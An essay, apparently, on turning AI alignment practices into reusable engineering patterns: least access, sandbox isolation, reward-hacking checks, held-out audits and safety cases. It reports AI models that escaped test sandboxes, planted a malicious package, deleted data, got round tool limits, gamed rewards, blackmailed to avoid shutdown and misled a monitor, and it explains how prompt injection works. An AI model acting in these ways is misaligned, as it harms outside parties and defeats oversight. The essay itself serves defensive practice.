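An alignment practice can be written as a pattern if it solves a problem that recurs across teams; otherwise no one will read the write-up. The solution has to have worked more than once, which is roughly the rule that Gamma and colleagues set for their design patterns. Successes at several companies are stronger evidence than repeated successes at one, because a method may depend on one company's equipment or staff. A team also has to be able to tell whether the solution worked in its own system. Uncertainty about this was the most common difficulty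 among the developers who designed a health service.

The table applies the conditions to five practices. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it.

| Practice | Does the problem recur across teams? | Has the solution worked more than once? | Can a team tell whether it worked? | Ready for a pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent only the access it needs | Yes, wherever an agent has tools | Yes, for decades in ordinary software | Yes, by attempting a forbidden action | Yes |
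| Confirming that a test environment is isolated | Yes, wherever a test could touch live systems | Yes, though some agents have broken out | Mostly, since unknown flaws stay hidden | Yes |
| Checking for reward hacking | Where an automatic score guides the work | Partly, at one company | Partly, since cheating also earns high scores | Yes, as a check before training |
| Auditing on cases unlike the training cases | Yes, wherever a team adapts a model | Yes, but mainly at one company | Partly, depending on the cases it chooses | Yes, with warnings |
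| Training a model's character | Rarely, outside companies that build models | At one company, with uneven results | Poorly | Not yet |

### Giving an agent only the access it needs

An agent that handles insurance claims reads text written by strangers. A language model receives its instructions and that text together, so a fraudster can write a command into the claim form and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, after SQL injection. Databases have placeholders that keep commands separate from data, but language models have nothing as reliable.

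*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for limiting the damage a large language model (LLM) agent can do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The patterns enforce this rule to different degrees.

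| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What remains possible, or what the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action-Selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan-Then-Execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Planted text can change the wording of an email, but not add a new action |
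| LLM Map-Reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something harmless, such as yes or no | A planted file can get itself counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Planted text can make the reading model return a wrong value |
| Code-Then-Execute | The agent writes a program first, and the program then handles the data | Planted text can still change the content of a message |
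| Context-Minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The pattern stops only some attacks by users |

In the insurer's case, the map-reduce pattern would let one model read each claim and return only a category and an amount, in a fixed format. Ordinary software would then decide where the claim goes, so an instruction written in the claim, such as "approve this and pay today", would have no effect. The claimant could still lie about the amount, as they could on a paper form.

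Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately designed their patterns to stop agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while such agents depend on today's kind of language model. In their ten worked designs, the assistant for searching a user's files can use any of four patterns, but the software engineering agent can use only the dual model pattern. They consider other defenses weaker, because filters that look for suspicious text make attacks harder without ruling them out, and people who have to confirm every sensitive action get tired and approve unsafe ones. The worked designs show that the patterns fit several kinds of product, but not how often a team new to the patterns would implement one correctly.

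Restricting access is also useful when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models overstepped on their own. Some worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Others used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web-fetching tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judges that the impact was minimal. These cases suggest that restricting one tool achieves little if the agent can reach the same place by another route.

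A team can test for this directly, and the result is clearer than for most practices in this field. The team logs in with the agent's own credentials, tries to read a file or make a payment that should be off limits to the agent, and checks that the system refuses.

### Confirming that a test environment is isolated

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

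In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

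These failures were rare enough for ordinary sampling to miss. An initial search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents involving six runs. At about one run in 23,500, a team that read a hundred records would almost certainly have found nothing. The search also missed a group of records that contained the fourth incident. Testing the connection itself would have been far quicker and more reliable.

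Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a procedure for its testing partners, which already reads much like the solution section of a pattern:

1. Block all internet access except the connection to the model, and verify the settings before every evaluation.
2. Ask the model to look for weaknesses in the environment and then to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
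3. Confirm that the task can be solved. Agents that face an impossible task often look for a solution outside the permitted area.
4. Phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that there is no access may be false, and it gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.
5. Monitor the run, and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits.

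Most ordinary teams can't carry out the second step. Its result is also less certain than it looks, because a model that fails to escape a hundred times may succeed on the next attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. But the first and third steps need no knowledge of alignment, and they address mistakes that any team can make. For example, the insurer's test system might be able to send letters to real customers.

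Isolation does not improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the events mostly as operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A pattern for isolation should therefore include a warning that a successful isolation test does not show what the model would do without isolation.

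### Checking for reward hacking before training

Suppose the insurer scores its claims agent on the share of claims it closes within a day. The agent could raise its score by asking customers for documents they have already sent and closing their claims as incomplete. Any team that trains a model against an automatic score, or picks the version with the best score, can run into this problem. Teams that adapt a model only by showing it good answers are less exposed.

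Anthropic trains its models in many environments, each a task with a way of scoring it. In April 2026 it froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt its system for reviewing them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Two months earlier it had discarded three days of training because a model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The same model was adding many disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty.

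To see what unchecked cheating does, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that cheating in training can spread into dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how much the checks achieved, because this model's training was concentrated on faulty environments.

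It is harder to tell whether the check worked, because a cheat and an honest solution can earn the same score. Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer. A pattern for ordinary teams would have to be modest. Before training, someone would try to get full marks without doing the task and confirm that an honest solution exists. After training, someone would read a sample of the highest-scoring results as well as the failures.

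### Auditing on cases unlike the training cases

A team that finds a fault in a model will usually collect examples of it, train the model on better answers and test it on similar examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested what this achieves on a fault that earlier research had found in models from several companies. In invented scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

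They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which gave it a reason to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Then they trained copies of it on different material. Sizes are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Training material | Size | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
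| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these scenarios. But in a broader automated audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anybody in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

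Training on test-like cases can therefore leave a team worse informed than before, because the fault remains but the test no longer reveals it.

Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training material on the same three scenarios, so the best version may have won partly because it happened to suit those scenarios. The broader audit reduces this concern, though it was also Anthropic's own. Most of the experiments were also limited to two sizes of Claude model.

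An audit of this kind can also show that a method works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents tuned their methods on public tests, and the best ones also worked on a test the agents had not used and in longer audit conversations. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, which an ordinary team could manage.

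Written as a pattern for such a team, the practice might look like this.

> *Name.* Audit on Unlike Cases, also Held-Out Audit. *Context.* A team has changed a model, through training or new instructions, to stop it from doing something wrong, and the fault has become rare in the team's tests. *Problem.* The model may have learned to behave well only in cases like those it was corrected on. If the tests resemble those cases, the team will not see the fault elsewhere. *Competing pressures.* Cases close to the original fault are quick to write and easy to score. Cases far from it take longer, and people may disagree about the right answer. Teams are also tempted to train on every good case, but a case used in training can no longer serve as a test. *Solution.* The team describes the fault in one sentence that does not mention the situation in which it appeared. Somebody who does not prepare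 the training material then writes new cases in which the same fault could occur, but with a different task, wording, role and set of tools. The team keeps these cases out of training and runs them before and after the change, together with the usual tests and a sample of ordinary work. It keeps the change if the fault has become rarer in both sets and the ordinary work has not suffered. If the fault has become rarer only in the usual tests, the correction is too narrow, so the team looks for the cause and trains on more varied examples that explain why the right action is right. *How to tell whether it worked.* The audit is informative if it found the fault before the change. If the original model already passed every unlike case, the team needs harder ones. *Consequences.* The team learns about a narrow correction before its customers do. It has to produce a second set of cases, and replace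 some of them whenever it has used them to choose between several versions. The audit covers only differences that somebody thought of. *Known uses.* Anthropic compared methods of training Claude in this way, and researchers in its fellowship programme used the audit to check corrections for ten faults.

The insurer's team could use this pattern on the agent that closes claims as incomplete. The agent's fault is misstating the condition of its work to meet a target. If the team corrected this fault on car-insurance claims, the unlike cases might include a report to a manager, a conversation with an impatient customer, and a home-insurance claim where the pressure comes from a colleague's praise instead of a numerical target.

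Tests should also vary the agent's name. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Many companies give their assistants their own names, so they should at least test under the name customers will see.

The audit needs enough cases. If the fault occurs in 20% of unlike cases before the change, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, at the usual p = 0.05, needs about

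7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² = 196 cases

for each version of the model. Running both versions on the same cases would reduce this somewhat. A clean result also says less than it seems to. If the fault appears in none of 100 cases, the true rate in cases of that kind could still be about 3%, since a fault that common would go unseen in roughly one audit out of twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The hardest part is thinking of the right differences, which still takes expertise even with the pattern. Anthropic audits its models at length, yet its September assessment reports that these audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in the four incidents. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. A catalogue could pass on such additions as a growing list of things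 to vary.

### Training a model's character

Anthropic designs some of its training to shape a model's general character instead of correcting particular faults. Its constitution for Claude describes how the model should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. In the best case, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

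This practice meets none of the three conditions well. Most teams rent a finished model or lightly adapt one, and they lack the access and the tens of millions of tokens of suitable documents that the method used. The results come from one company, and the researchers warn that undocumented details may matter when others try the method. It is also hard to tell whether the training has worked. Trained models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

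Some of the reasoning would still be useful to ordinary teams. The most important step in preparing the advice conversations was a final rewrite of each answer to fit the constitution. Misbehaviour in the scenarios was about 1% with that step and 19% without it. A team with a written policy could check every training example against the policy before using it. But this suggestion is for teams already training a model, and the evidence for it comes from a single comparison.

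### Advice that goes out of date

Alignment methods may change too quickly to catalogue. For example, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, "shifted substantially" within a year, towards work that could improve safety in the next 6 to 18 months. A catalogue that took two years to compile would come out after that period had ended.

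Developers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts to look for signs of bad intentions, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well its newest model's reasoning can be monitored. Written reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident, one of its monitors accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated and raised no alarm. If this method had been written up as a pattern in 2025, it would now need a long list of exceptions.

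Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues reported training that carried over to very different situations, but they chose the best of many training sets, while Lindsey describes what usually happens, so both can be right. A reader who copied Kutasov and colleagues' method would be more likely to get the poor generalisation Lindsey describes.

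If training usually generalises poorly, a catalogue should leave out most training recipes. It would have more reason to include audits that test models on cases unlike those in training, because these audits are designed to reveal that failure. Audits also go out of date more slowly than training recipes, because a team can use the same audit on methods invented later.

Automated research supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point didn't help. If agents can find good training methods in half-hour experiments, a written recipe saves little effort, though the team still has to choose a test that measures the right thing. Anthropic has released the software for others to use on their own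 models, but cautioned that such audits only approximate real misbehaviour and that nobody had tested whether the gains last through extensive further training.

### What borrowed practices can offer

Defenders of a catalogue can reply that much of the useful advice is far older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of giving each program only the access it needs. Engineers have long separated test systems from live ones, and statisticians have long tested predictions on data they didn't use to make them.

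*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a pattern language for AI agents, has a similar mixture. Eight of its twelve patterns adapt familiar engineering measures, such as rate limits and a circuit breaker that stops an agent from wasting money on a failing model service. The other four are new, including Prompt Guard, which scans incoming text for known forms of prompt injection. Prompt Guard can reject harmless text, and it will need regular updates as attackers change their wording, whereas an agent that has no tool for making payments needs no such updates.

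The reply holds for the top two rows of the table and partly for the audit. But the most stable practices act on the model's surroundings, so they limit the harm a misaligned model can do without making it pursue what its users intend. The principle of least access is also stable only in outline. Nobody in 1975 had to consider that a program might use a link-shortening service to get around a restriction, so someone would have to maintain the pattern's examples and tests even if its main advice never changed.

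An ordinary team may find that trade-off acceptable, because it can't change much about a rented model's character but does decide what the model is allowed to access. The wrongly connected tests also show that a company with many alignment specialists can get older, more routine practices wrong.

### Templates for arguing that an AI system is safe

Patterns can also help a team explain to others why its system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, written mostly by CSIRO researchers, offers reusable templates that each link a claim to an argument and then to evidence. The claim might be that the system cannot do something harmful or that it stays within set limits. The argument might compare the system with an existing one, and the evidence might be test results, expert judgement or records from use.

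Earlier templates covered narrower cases. One dealt with hazards and sensors in autonomous vehicles, and another supports the claim that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, which is a question for the companies that build the most capable models. The CSIRO researchers wanted arguments that teams could reuse across different kinds of models and stages of development, and they added four patterns for difficulties that AI makes common.

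Two of these difficulties apply to the insurer. Often nobody knows the right answer for every case, so the team can't say that the model sorts 99% of claims correctly. It can argue instead that the model does no worse than the clerks, using a sample of claims that both have sorted as evidence. This argument is only as good as the comparison, and nobody may ever have checked how accurate the clerks are.

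The supplier of a rented model may also change it without telling the team, leaving a safety case that describes a system no longer in use. One of the patterns ties the case to repeated tests, so that an update triggers a review of the claims that depend on the old model. An audit on unlike cases would suit this pattern, because the team can rerun it on the new version and compare the results.

The templates do less well on the second condition. The researchers illustrate them with one case, an AI system for evaluating government tenders, which they examined themselves. A neat set of claims also would not show that the evidence is good, as the inquiry into the Nimrod found. The researchers suggest that a government body or accredited outsider could check each case and a public registry could store it. This would give a safety case the reader it needs, but it is only a proposal.

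### Who would ask for these practices

The laws written specifically for advanced AI mostly don't apply to ordinary teams. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. An insurer may have the revenue, but it doesn't train models of that size. New York's RAISE Act, which targets similar companies, takes effect in January 2027.

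The EU's AI Act reaches further, but its most relevant duties do not yet create pressure. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on these duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning by a small team uses a tiny fraction of that. The Act also requires risk management, testing and human oversight for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators have backed a delay until December 2027. The list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so a model that sorts claims may fall outside it even then.

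Older and more general laws bind ordinary teams now. The table shows what some of them ask for.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Nearest practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Any organisation handling personal data under the regulation | Suitable security, including regular tests of whether it works | Least access and isolation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that let software alone make decisions with serious effects on people | Safeguards, usually including a person who can review the decision | Least access, by withholding the power to decide |
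| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion | An independent bias audit within the past year | An audit, but of selection rates |
| Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | Most companies that develop or use AI in the state | No harmful uses such as intentional discrimination | Any testing |

The Texas law also gives companies a reason to test their systems. It provides a defence to a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. However, it doesn't require companies to look for alignment faults in particular.

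Data protection law gives the strongest support to limiting an agent's access. If the insurer's agent could read every customer's medical file to sort windscreen claims, the data regulator could object without knowing anything about alignment. No law in the table requires anyone to check whether a correction works on cases unlike the original, or whether a model got its score by legitimate means.

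Contracts could fill part of the gap. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its isolation procedure. It does not ask this of customers who use its standard models, as most ordinary teams do. A large buyer could require an audit on unlike cases in a purchase contract, as government departments already do with other kinds of test. Otherwise someone inside the company, either a risk manager or the team itself, has to request the audit, and it competes with everything else due that month.
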